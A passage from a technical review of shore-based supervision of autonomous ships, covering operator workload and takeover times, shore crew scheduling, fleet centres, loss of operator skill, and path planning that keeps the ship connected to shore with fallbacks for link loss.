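The idea of one operator supervising six ships comes from MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships that began in 2013. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) reports that MUNIN suggested the operator actively check each ship for five minutes and then passively watch all six for half an hour. The project did not explain how it arrived at the number or the routine, and it described the results as inconclusive.

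Arholm tested how the number of ships affects the operator supervising them, for a master's thesis at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN. Thirteen men with some navigation experience monitored one, three or six simulated ships in four scenarios, three of which included a staged incident. Those with three or six ships reported lower awareness of the situation and a higher workload than those with one. The groups had only four or five people each, and the interface was a first version, so the result is suggestive at most.

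Veitch and colleagues ran a larger simulator experiment with 32 participants, some of them navigators and some gamers. Each participant dealt with two critical events. In one, the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and in the other, the operator had to notice the problem and take over. The researchers varied five conditions at random:

| Condition | Settings | Finding |
|---|---|---|
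| Background | Gamer or navigator | Neither group did better overall |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | More monitoring affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Ships supervised | 1 or 3 | Worse performance with 3 |
| Time to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

This experiment is the best evidence that supervising even three ships can impair an operator's response. It doesn't establish a maximum, because a drop in performance may be tolerable if the planner can keep the ship safe in the meantime. The time limits were also much shorter than those in most encounters at sea, so the results apply more to sudden emergencies than to routine calls.

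Two smaller studies observed operators monitoring ships. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (2018), six participants supervised simulated cargo ships through a prototype built on an ordinary bridge system, and they still ran into perceptual limits even though the individual components were supposedly reliable. In *Multi-vessel Monitoring*, Murai (2026) recorded the gaze and heart activity of a captain who monitored four ships using replayed voyage data. The captain's gaze varied with how congested the water was, while mental workload stayed stable. But a replay doesn't respond to commands, so the captain never had to resolve an emergency on one ship while the other three sailed on.

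### How long a takeover takes

A survey of captains gives some idea of how long it takes to understand a situation without having followed it. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 captains about being called by a junior officer in charge of the ship. They treated the ship as "autonomous" from the captain's point of view, since the captain becomes involved only when the officer calls. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation.

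| | Time to take over | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

In the most stressful cases, this left an average of 5 minutes for the manoeuvre. The ship in the head-on example needs exactly that long, so there would be no time for a call to wait in a queue. Some captains were also slower than average. Nine of the 47 needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest estimate was ten. Experience made almost no difference to the estimates.

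The captains were recalling past events, and their times include the walk to the bridge. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that put takeover at around 20 seconds or more for a person already in the control room. However, a colleague on the bridge can tell a captain what is going on, while a shore operator taking over a ship with no crew has to rely on alarms and messages. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and messages that way.

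### Where the errors arise

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance*, looked for the stage at which a remote operator is most likely to make an error. They studied ships with both a crew on board and operators ashore. They used collision reports to identify nine collision-avoidance tasks, such as predicting the risk and communicating with the other ship. Ten experts then discussed how each task could fail if the person responsible were ashore. Their discussion produced a list of 14 errors in three stages: perceiving the situation, deciding what to do, and carrying it out.

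Experts rated each error for occurrence, severity and detection, as in the comparison of control modes by Fan and colleagues. They could divide a rating between grades if they were unsure. A Bayesian network combined the three ratings into one distribution over five grades of risk, from very low to very high, which count as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. For a confusing screen, the distribution was 1, 24, 43, 28 and 4 per cent, which gives a score of 52.5. The six highest scores were:

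| Error | Stage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated interaction with the system and failed handover | Decision | 70.0 |
| Inexperience in emergencies and errors of judgement | Decision | 61.2 |
| Confusing information on the screen | Perception | 52.5 |
| Poor seamanship and incorrect operation | Execution | 51.8 |
| Failure to identify ships on the route | Perception | 50.6 |
| Overconfidence and failure to transfer control | Decision | 50.0 |

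The decision stage as a whole scored 58.7, compared with 48.4 for perception and 47.2 for execution. Zhou and colleagues conclude that poor coordination between human and computer during the decision stage is a key factor, and they recommend clearer interfaces and a standard procedure for transferring control.

The finding depends heavily on the first error in the table, which has 39 per cent of the weight in its stage. Without it, the decision stage would score about 52 and lead only narrowly. That error also combines two different failures, so a designer cannot tell whether to work on the interaction or on the handover. In tests, the scores responded sensibly to changed ratings, but this does not show that real operators make these errors in these proportions.

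The result is still plausible. Zhou and colleagues note that operators with several ships often rely on the system's plans. An operator who has just switched from another ship may approve a path from a shortlist without understanding the encounter, and a better sensor would not prevent that.

### Putting a number on workload

A scheduler or an optimiser needs workload as a number. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Team task complexity analysis in MASS operation using a fuzzy TOPSIS method*, calculated the complexity of nine tasks for a team with a master ashore and one crew member on board. They drew each task as a network and measured four properties: the number and variety of actions, the logical links between them, the flow of information, and the instruments involved. Each measure is an entropy,

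H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the network's nodes that belong to a given type. When the master directs the response to an emergency, for example, the task has seven actions. Three have the same pattern of links, and the other four each have a pattern of their own. The entropy is therefore 2.13. If all seven had the same pattern, it would be zero.

The "fuzzy" part is how the weights are set. Thirty-one experts rated the importance of each property, and they could split their answers between ratings. An answer split equally between "low" and "medium" counts as 0.396. The researchers combined these ratings with entropy weights and ranked the tasks with TOPSIS, which can also rank paths by their distance from an ideal.

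The ranking has a serious problem. Before applying TOPSIS, Tao and colleagues divided each task's four values by their sum, so every task had the same total. This removes most of the difference between simple and complex tasks, so the ranking mainly reflects how each task's total is split among the four properties.

| Task | Sum of the four original values | Published rank |
|---|---|---|
| Crew member monitors the manoeuvring system | 7.3 | 1 |
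| Master directs the response to an emergency | 9.7 | 2 |
| Master approves and switches control modes | 10.9 | 3 |
| Master monitors whether the ship is within its operating limits | 10.7 | 4 |
| Master monitors the weather display | 8.3 | 9 |

The top-ranked task has the second-lowest sum of the nine. If the researchers had applied their weights to the original values, approving and switching control modes would have ranked first, which fits better with the concern about failed handovers. The final scores also range only from 0.063 to 0.068. A centre should not use them to set staffing levels, although the original measurements may help a designer find and simplify complicated procedures.

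Another approach treats the operator's capacity as one of the causes of an accident. *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* (2022) uses a Bayesian network for an autonomous passenger ferry in trial operation. Its indicators cover technical equipment, the environment and the capacity of the remote supervisors. The most critical were strong wind, battery health, communication delay and the rate of lost data packets.

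The queue could provide an input to such a network. Suppose a passage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of control if the operator is free, and 4 in 10,000 if the operator is busy. With six ships, the operator is busy 40 per cent of the time and the overall chance is 2.2 in 10,000. With ten ships, it is 3 in 10,000. Adding the four ships increases the risk to every ship by more than a third, but the owner of any single ship would not see this increase.

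### Scheduling the shore crew

Much of the demand on operators' attention is predictable, because a control centre knows when its ships will reach ports and narrow channels. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) builds on MUNIN's plan to vary the number of ships per operator with how difficult the waters are. An operator would have fewer than six ships in complex areas and probably only one during mooring. A shift would mix these duties to keep the work varied and the load manageable.

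A scheduler can express this as a constraint. If a_i(t) is the share of an operator's time that ship i needs at time t, and A(t) is the number of operators on duty, then

Σ a_i(t) ≤ c × A(t) at every time t

where c is below 1 to leave time for unexpected calls. In the queueing example, keeping the average wait to 8 minutes would mean setting c at 0.4.

When a schedule breaks this constraint, the centre can add an operator or change the ships' arrival times. Suppose two ships are due at the same narrow channel at 14:00, each needs an operator for 40 minutes, and only one operator is available. If one ship is 72 nautical miles away, slowing from 12 knots to 10.8 delays its arrival by 40 minutes, when the operator becomes free. The slower speed will probably save fuel too. A planner that optimised each ship separately would not find this solution, because the conflict appears only when the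 ships are planned together.

Sharing ships between operators is even more effective. If two operators each supervise six ships, a ship that calls for help waits 8 minutes on average. If they share all twelve and whoever is free takes the next call, the average wait falls to 2.3 minutes. However, the operator who answers may know nothing about the ship, which slows the takeover. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two roles that could help. A backup operator follows the navigational information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator stays on standby until the system sends a request for help. A centre could assign backup operators to ships in difficult waters and share passive operators among the other ships.

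Porathe also proposes giving the ship's automation "operator readiness levels", which indicate how long its operator may need to respond. Whether that is "six seconds or six minutes" depends, he says, on how complex the situation is and how closely the operator has been following it. Two ships closing at 30 knots would get about 3 nautical miles closer in the extra time. A planner could use the readiness level to call a busy operator earlier.

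### A screen for getting back into the loop

To shorten the takeover itself, Porathe sketches an alarm screen that displays only what an operator needs to understand the situation quickly:

- an icon for the type of encounter, with the other ship drawn as it would look from the bridge;
- a countdown to the moment when the automation will carry out its own manoeuvre;
- the weather, light and visibility;
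- the automation's analysis, including the collision rule it is applying;
- the recommended manoeuvre and any alternatives, which the operator can select with a click.

The operator could also click on another ship's alternative route to correct the planner's prediction. This would be useful when the other ship has agreed by radio to turn. Officers in the 2026 study of explanations took control partly to make such agreements, and with this option they could update the planner instead. Manual control remains available as a last resort.

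Porathe illustrates the need for alternatives with the *Viking Sky*, a cruise ship that lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway in 2019 with 1,373 people aboard. In his reconstruction, written before the final accident report, low lubricating oil triggered an automatic shutdown of the diesel generators to protect them from damage. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding. A button to defer the shutdown would have let the crew risk damaging the engines to save the ship.

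The screen is a proposed design that depends on the automation classifying the situation correctly. If the planner has mistaken a drifting boat for a buoy, a clear display will make the mistake more convincing. The countdown is safer than waiting indefinitely for an answer, but in a busy centre the planner's choice will often go ahead because nobody had time to examine it.

Touch signals may also help operators. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitoring autonomous ground and aerial vehicles rated their awareness higher with touch signals, with or without visual ones, than with visual signals alone. The touch signals did not increase their workload. The study did not involve ships, but a shore operator looking at one ship's chart could similarly miss a visual signal about another ship.

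### Fleet centres in Japan and Norway

Japan has gone furthest in building centres for several ships. Nippon Foundation's *Fleet Operation Center Completed to Provide Remote Navigation Support* (2024) describes a centre in Nishinomiya that is part of MEGURI2040, the foundation's autonomous-ship programme. In the programme's first stage, a centre could support only one ship at a time. The new one divides the work between booths:

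- operators in a fleet monitoring booth watch several ships;
- a navigation officer in a separate booth supports one ship;
- an engineer in another booth supports one ship's engines;
- staff approve voyage plans at a briefing table.

This layout avoids the worst problem with the one-operator queue, because a navigation officer can concentrate on a ship that needs help while somebody else watches the fleet. The limit on fleet size is then how many ships need a navigation officer at the same time.

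A second centre fits into a trailer, with one booth for a navigator and one for an engineer. According to the Nippon Foundation's *World's First "Mobile Fleet Operation Center" Completed to Provide Remote Navigational Support* (2025), its remote-support equipment cost about 30 million yen ($200,000), and a vehicle can tow the centre to safety if a disaster threatens.

The Nippon Foundation (2026) reported that three of the programme's ships passed inspection as autonomous vessels between December 2025 and March 2026 and entered commercial service. It later told IMO's safety committee that the two centres had supported its four ships in commercial operation. This shows that a centre can support several working ships, but a team of specialists supporting four ships is very different from one operator supervising six. Kato's study used even more people per ship. One remote operator kept watch,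 a more senior one decided on evasive manoeuvres, and at least one qualified person remained on board with priority over both.

In Norway, the operating company Massterly has increased the number of ships each operator supervises. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports approval for one ship in July 2025, two ships per operator in October, and the start of a three-ship trial in February 2026. The ships still had bridge crews, and Kongsberg Maritime, a partner in the project, describes tests in which a technician ashore manages tasks on three ships alongside the chief engineer's role. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether one person can avoid collisions for three ships. Its display does suit supervising several ships, because it always shows a summary of all three and has a "high attention mode" for the one that needs help.

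### Losing the skill to take over

Better planners would make the queue much shorter. If each ship called only once a month, one operator could in theory supervise a hundred ships and be busy less than 3 per cent of the time. But an operator with six such ships would handle one call every fifteen eight-hour shifts. Porathe warns that people who seldom intervene lose their skills and their "ship sense", the feel for how a vessel is moving. The remaining calls would also tend to be the hardest, since the planner would have dealt with the easy ones.

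He doubts that operators who long ago lost the skill of manoeuvring a ship could manage fully manual control. He suggests that they set a heading and speed, or drag waypoints on a chart, and leave the steering to the automation. This takes less skill with the controls, but the operator still has to judge which heading is safe.

It is unclear how much seagoing experience this judgement requires. The 16 deck officers in Kato's study tried remote collision avoidance in a simulator and then rated a list of skills. They considered every skill necessary and emphasised experience on board. Kato concludes that such experience is essential and that the person who decides on manoeuvres may need more than five years of it. However, the gamers in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues performed about as well as the navigators. Kato's study collected opinions, and officers who have spent their careers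 at sea are likely to value that experience. Veitch and colleagues measured performance, but a test lasting a minute may not require much experience. If Kato is right, centres will eventually have trouble recruiting, because new officers can't gain that experience on ships without crews.

Experience doesn't protect operators from trusting automation too much. Arholm cites a 1994 study in which pilots were more prone to this than students. Arholm also cites a more recent maritime experiment with 12 people, in which all but one of the participants without specific training missed an automation failure that triggered no alarm. Monitoring time had a minor effect in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, but this doesn't rule out skill loss over months, because 30 minutes of passive watching can cause boredom but not the loss of a skill.

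Minimising operator time makes this problem worse, because the optimiser eliminates the routine interventions that keep operators in practice. A centre could instead set a minimum for operator time. For example, in two easy encounters per shift, the planner could prompt the operator to propose a manoeuvre before it displays its own. At four minutes each, these exercises would take less than 2 per cent of an eight-hour shift, and the centre could schedule them for times when no other ship is likely to need help. Operators would still need regular simulator practice for rare emergencies, and the staffing plan should include those hours as well as the hours on watch.

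## Planning a path that keeps the shore connection

Even an operator with the time and skill to take over needs a working link to the ship. The link's capacity depends largely on the ship's position, so the choice of path also affects when the shore can intervene. A planner can account for link capacity just as it does for delay or fuel.

### What the links can carry

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in a review of satellite and shore networks for ships under remote control, give these figures for the main links:

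| Link | Data rate | Range or coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | 500 Mbit/s to 5 Gbit/s | Usually under 100 m, up to 10 km with a fixed service |
| 4G | 75 Mbit/s from the ship, 300 Mbit/s to it | Usually under 2 km, 30–50 km with directional antennas |
| 5G, millimetre wave | 20 Gbit/s | 1–3 km |
| 5G, low frequencies | 1 Gbit/s | 10–30 km |
| VHF radio | Up to 307 kbit/s | Up to 85 km |
| HF radio | 240 kbit/s | 1,000–3,000 km |
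| Global Xpress (geostationary satellites) | 5 Mbit/s from the ship, 50 Mbit/s to it | Worldwide except the polar regions |
| Starlink (low-orbit satellites) | Up to 400 Mbit/s to the ship | Worldwide, but some areas lack ground stations |
| Iridium (low-orbit satellites) | 4.7 kbit/s | Worldwide, including the poles |

Most of these are best-case rates. A 4G trial network off Qingdao reached 30 kilometres out to sea, but its peak rate was only 7 Mbit/s. The Iridium figure, however, is for a basic service, and the company now sells much faster ones.

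A supervised ship sends far more data than it receives. According to Hu and colleagues, commands need only 1 to 10 kbit/s, while high-definition video needs 0.2 to 10 Mbit/s. Sending all the sensor data ashore takes at least 6 Mbit/s, more than Global Xpress can carry from the ship. They estimate that compression could reduce this to about 125 kbit/s. High-definition video alone needs at least 200 kbit/s, so the operator would probably see processed data or occasional images instead of a live picture.

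In port, 5G or Wi-Fi can carry several video streams. Along the coast, the ship depends on 4G and low-frequency 5G, which may have gaps behind islands or between masts. On the open sea it needs satellites, which cost more, and geostationary satellites don't cover the areas near the poles. Over a 4.7 kbit/s link, an operator could receive an alarm and order the ship to stop, but could not see what was ahead. A link may therefore be good enough for supervision but not for remote control, so a path planner needs data on which of these each stretch of water allows.

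### How much delay matters

Hu and colleagues put Starlink's delay at about 27 milliseconds. A geostationary satellite orbits about 35,800 kilometres up, so a signal relayed through one takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel from ship to shore. An operator's response to something on the screen then reaches the ship at least 0.48 seconds after the event, plus the operator's reaction time.

Delays of this size affect fine steering. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering mobile robots first became significantly slower when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds, and they steered less accurately as the delay grew.

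A large ship responds much more slowly than a robot. Yim and Park (2021), in *Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship’s Collision in Re-Mote Maneuvering of Autonomous Ships*, used a ship-handling simulator to estimate how long a 172-metre cargo ship could delay its turn before it would collide. The averages ranged from about 7 seconds to nearly 13 minutes, depending on the encounter, rudder angle and speed. In one scenario, the average fell from 12.7 minutes at the lowest speed to 2.2 minutes at the highest. Even 7 seconds is about 15 times the delay over a geostationary satellite link. For a ship like this in open water, that delay matters little, but a break in the connection could use up all the time available. Delay matters more during berthing, which requires precise steering, but ports usually have the fastest links.

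### Adding the connection to the path cost

The planner first needs a coverage map of expected link quality at each position. Kalliovaara, Talmola and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Mobile Network Quality for Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels*, measured 4G and 5G signals along a route through the archipelago between Finland and Sweden, and found reliable coverage at frequencies below 1 GHz. Engineering News' *European Space Agency cofunds autonomous shipping project* describes a system for Seafar, a remote vessel operator, that is meant to switch automatically from mobile networks to satellite and provide a "connectivity heatmap" so that shipowners can plan for black spots.

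Baruffa, Rugini and colleagues (2025), in *Radio-Coverage-Aware Path Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles*, put such a map into the cost of a path:

path cost = Σ max(1 − αR_k, 0) × d_k

Here d_k is the length of stretch k, R_k is the quality of its link from 0 to 1, and α sets how much the connection matters. If α is 0.5, a mile with a perfect link counts as half a mile, and a mile with no link counts in full. If α is 1 or more, miles with a perfect link count as zero, so a longer route there scores no worse than a shorter one. Baruffa and colleagues designed the method for robots that send images to a server for processing. In simulation, the robots stayed connected for longer, with only a moderate increase in path length.

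A hypothetical ship travels at 12 knots and can take three routes to the same port. Its link to shore is either perfect or absent, and α is 0.5.

| Route | Length (nautical miles) | Time | Distance without a link | Longest gap | Path cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24 | 120 minutes | 9.0 | 45 minutes | 16.5 |
| Through the islands | 26 | 130 minutes | 4.8, in eight gaps | 3 minutes | 15.4 |
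| Along the coast | 27 | 135 minutes | 1.0, in two gaps | 2.5 minutes | 14.0 |

The planner chooses the coastal route, which takes 15 minutes longer than the direct one. Suppose the ship then gets 12 minutes' warning of an oncoming vessel. As in the earlier head-on encounter, this leaves 3.5 minutes to spare after the handover and the turn. On the direct route, the whole encounter could fall within the 45-minute connection gap, and the operator would learn of it only afterwards. On the coastal route, even if a gap began when the warning came, the link would return in time for the operator to take over.

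With α below about 0.27, the planner would choose the direct route, so whoever sets α also decides how long the operator may be out of contact. A limit on the longest gap in contact is easier to justify, because it can be based directly on the time available in an encounter. A limit of 3.5 minutes excludes the direct route and leaves the island route as the shortest remaining option, though no value of α would select it in this example.

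The island route still loses the link eight times, and any of these gaps could interrupt a handover. *Connectivity-Aware UAV Path Planning with Aerial Coverage Maps* (2019), a study of drones, limits both the longest gap and the share of the path without a connection. A 10 per cent limit on that share would exclude the island route, where the share is 18 per cent. As with limits on risk, sometimes no path meets these limits, whereas a penalty for lost connection always produces a path, though it may be a poor one.

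*Trajectory Design for Cellular-Connected UAV Under Outage Duration Constraint* (2019) also limits the longest gap in the connection, and finds that a drone should fly in straight segments at full speed. A ship could speed up through a gap too, but it would then have less time to avoid traffic while out of contact.

Path planners designed to keep a vessel in contact with its own operator are much harder to find than those with other aims. In *Unified Design of Space-Air-Ground-Sea Integrated Maritime Communications* (2025), for example, an uncrewed vessel follows an optimised path to relay signals from a coastal mast to other users at sea.

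### A ship route planned for sending data

The closest maritime example is *Maritime Communication in Evaporation Duct Environment with Ship Trajectory Optimization* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In this paper, a ship collects data from ocean buoys and has to send 40 gigabytes to a coastal station before it reaches its destination. The ship transmits through an evaporation duct, a layer of air just above the sea in which humidity falls sharply with height. The duct traps radio waves and can carry them far beyond the horizon.

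The planner minimises two objectives, the time until the upload is complete and the total sailing time. It works as follows:

1. A radio simulation produces a map of signal loss in cells 50 metres wide. In a duct, the loss rises and falls with distance, so a ship sometimes gets a better signal by moving away from the station.
2. The planner divides the voyage into 20-second slots and chooses a heading for each. The heading may change by at most 45 degrees from one slot to the next.
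3. For each position, it calculates the data rate as B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the received signal power and N the noise power.
4. An evolutionary search called NSGA-II sorts the routes into fronts, and a particle-swarm search then refines the best ones.

Gao and colleagues simulated three voyages at 20 metres per second, or 39 knots, which is far faster than a cargo ship. For comparison, they planned each voyage again without the duct map, and assumed that the ship could then transmit only within its direct line of sight to the station, about 29 kilometres. These are the results for one representative route from each Pareto set, converted to minutes:

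| Distance from station at start and end | Sailing time in a straight line | With map: upload complete, arrival | Without map: upload complete, arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 km, 99 km | 101 | 46, 103 | 67, 138 |
| 99 km, 71 km | 101 | 52, 112 | 91, 138 |
| 99 km, 99 km | 117 | 52, 122 | 91, 162 |

With the map, the ship stays fairly close to the straight line, but without it, the ship must first sail towards the station. Much of the improvement therefore comes from letting the ship use the duct at all, and less from planning around the duct's details. The refined search also did better than NSGA-II alone, with a fastest upload of 44 minutes on the first voyage, compared with 63 for NSGA-II.

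The study is about data collection, and a good route for that may not suit supervision. On the first voyage, the upload is complete after 46 minutes, and the planner assigns no value to the connection for the remaining 57. A supervised ship, however, may need its operator at any time. To adapt the method for supervision, a designer would have to replace the total amount of data with a minimum data rate throughout the voyage or a limit on the longest gap in the connection.

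The map would also have to be reliable. Gao and colleagues assume a uniform duct of constant height, although real ducts change with the weather. They suggest updating the map every four to six hours in stable conditions and every hour in disturbed ones. Random errors in the map made their routes only slightly worse, but an operator who loses contact during an encounter cannot catch up later, as an upload can after a stretch of weak signal.

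### When the link fails

Once the link fails, the ship has to decide on its own how to avoid traffic, how fast to go, and whether to continue, wait or turn back. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which this goes wrong. An operator steering a crewless ship from shore sees that it will collide with a crewed vessel. The connection fails before the operator can act, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. The vessel's crew expects the ship to follow the COLREGs, but it doesn't, and the collision is fatal.

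Such a switch is especially risky if the operator took control because conditions were too difficult for the onboard planner, since losing the link returns the ship to that planner. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) addresses the same problem in cars. A car whose automation cannot handle rain might still drive in it under remote control. The paper proposes defining separate operating conditions for the remote-control system and giving it its own way to reach a low-risk state, which must work even with a degraded connection. For a ship, this would mean permitting remote control only where a fallback works without the shore.

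Stopping may not keep a ship safe after it loses its shore connection. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that a remotely driven car that brakes after losing its connection can be hit from behind, because neither the remote operator nor the following driver can react in time. The same can happen to a ship that stops in a narrow channel.

The planner therefore has to prepare a fallback for each stretch while the ship is still connected. In open water the ship might continue slowly, while in a channel it might carry on to a known anchorage. The operator can check these choices in advance, and the planner can reject any path with a stretch that has no workable fallback. The planner must also keep updating the fallbacks as traffic changes.

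Christensen and colleagues tested a fallback system that chooses a path once and does not replan, which is reasonable for a short wait but not for a 45-minute gap. The system also used OpenAI models that run on remote servers, so the boat would hold position if it lost the link completely.

The ship also needs a time limit after which it treats a lost connection as a failure. If the limit is too short, every brief dropout triggers the fallback, but if it is too long, the ship continues on an outdated command, covering 370 metres a minute at 12 knots.

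When the link returns, the operator has to find out what the ship did in the meantime. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) suggests that the system record where it acted on incomplete information. For instance, it might reroute a vessel near a port, flag that it had no weather reports, and submit the decision for the operator to confirm once the link is restored.

### Whether the detour is worth it

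Ma, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Key technologies of ship remote control system in inland waterways* that no wireless link is completely reliable, so a remotely controlled ship must stay safe even if it misses a command or receives a wrong one. In their design, the shore operator, the crew and the onboard system back each other up. If a ship has to be safe without its link anyway, taking a longer route to keep the link may seem pointless.

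Ma and colleagues tested it on two working vessels in busy Chinese waterways. A car ferry crossed the Yangtze repeatedly during a trial of about 90 minutes and met 12 ships within 300 metres. A container ship spent about three and a half hours on a canal route and had 33 encounters. The onboard system could avoid other vessels by itself, and both ships stayed within 20 metres of their planned line on the test stretches. This is good evidence that a ship can manage for a while without detailed commands, but they do not report deliberately cutting the link to shore.

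How far the objection holds depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose that on one in 500 passages along the direct route, a problem arises during the 45-minute gap that an operator would have resolved. If the fallback resolves 99 per cent of these problems, one passage in 50,000 ends in an accident. At €20 million per accident, the gap costs an average of €400 per passage, so a 15-minute detour costing €200 is worth taking. If the fallback resolves 99.9 per cent, the gap costs only €40 and the ship should take the direct route. The two options cost the same when the fallback resolves 99.5 per cent, and an owner would need thousands of realistic test cases to know whether a ship's fallback was above or below that rate.

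The detour may also add risk, since mobile coverage is usually best near the coast, where traffic is heavier and the water is shallower. A second satellite terminal could be a better solution. The detour would cost €60,000 a year at 300 passages, and a backup link bought with that money would also help if the first link failed where the map showed good coverage.

The objection is strongest for a ship under autonomous control in quiet open water. It doesn't apply where an operator has to steer, because every command then depends on the link. A planner should require an adequate link on those stretches and weigh link quality against its other objectives elsewhere.
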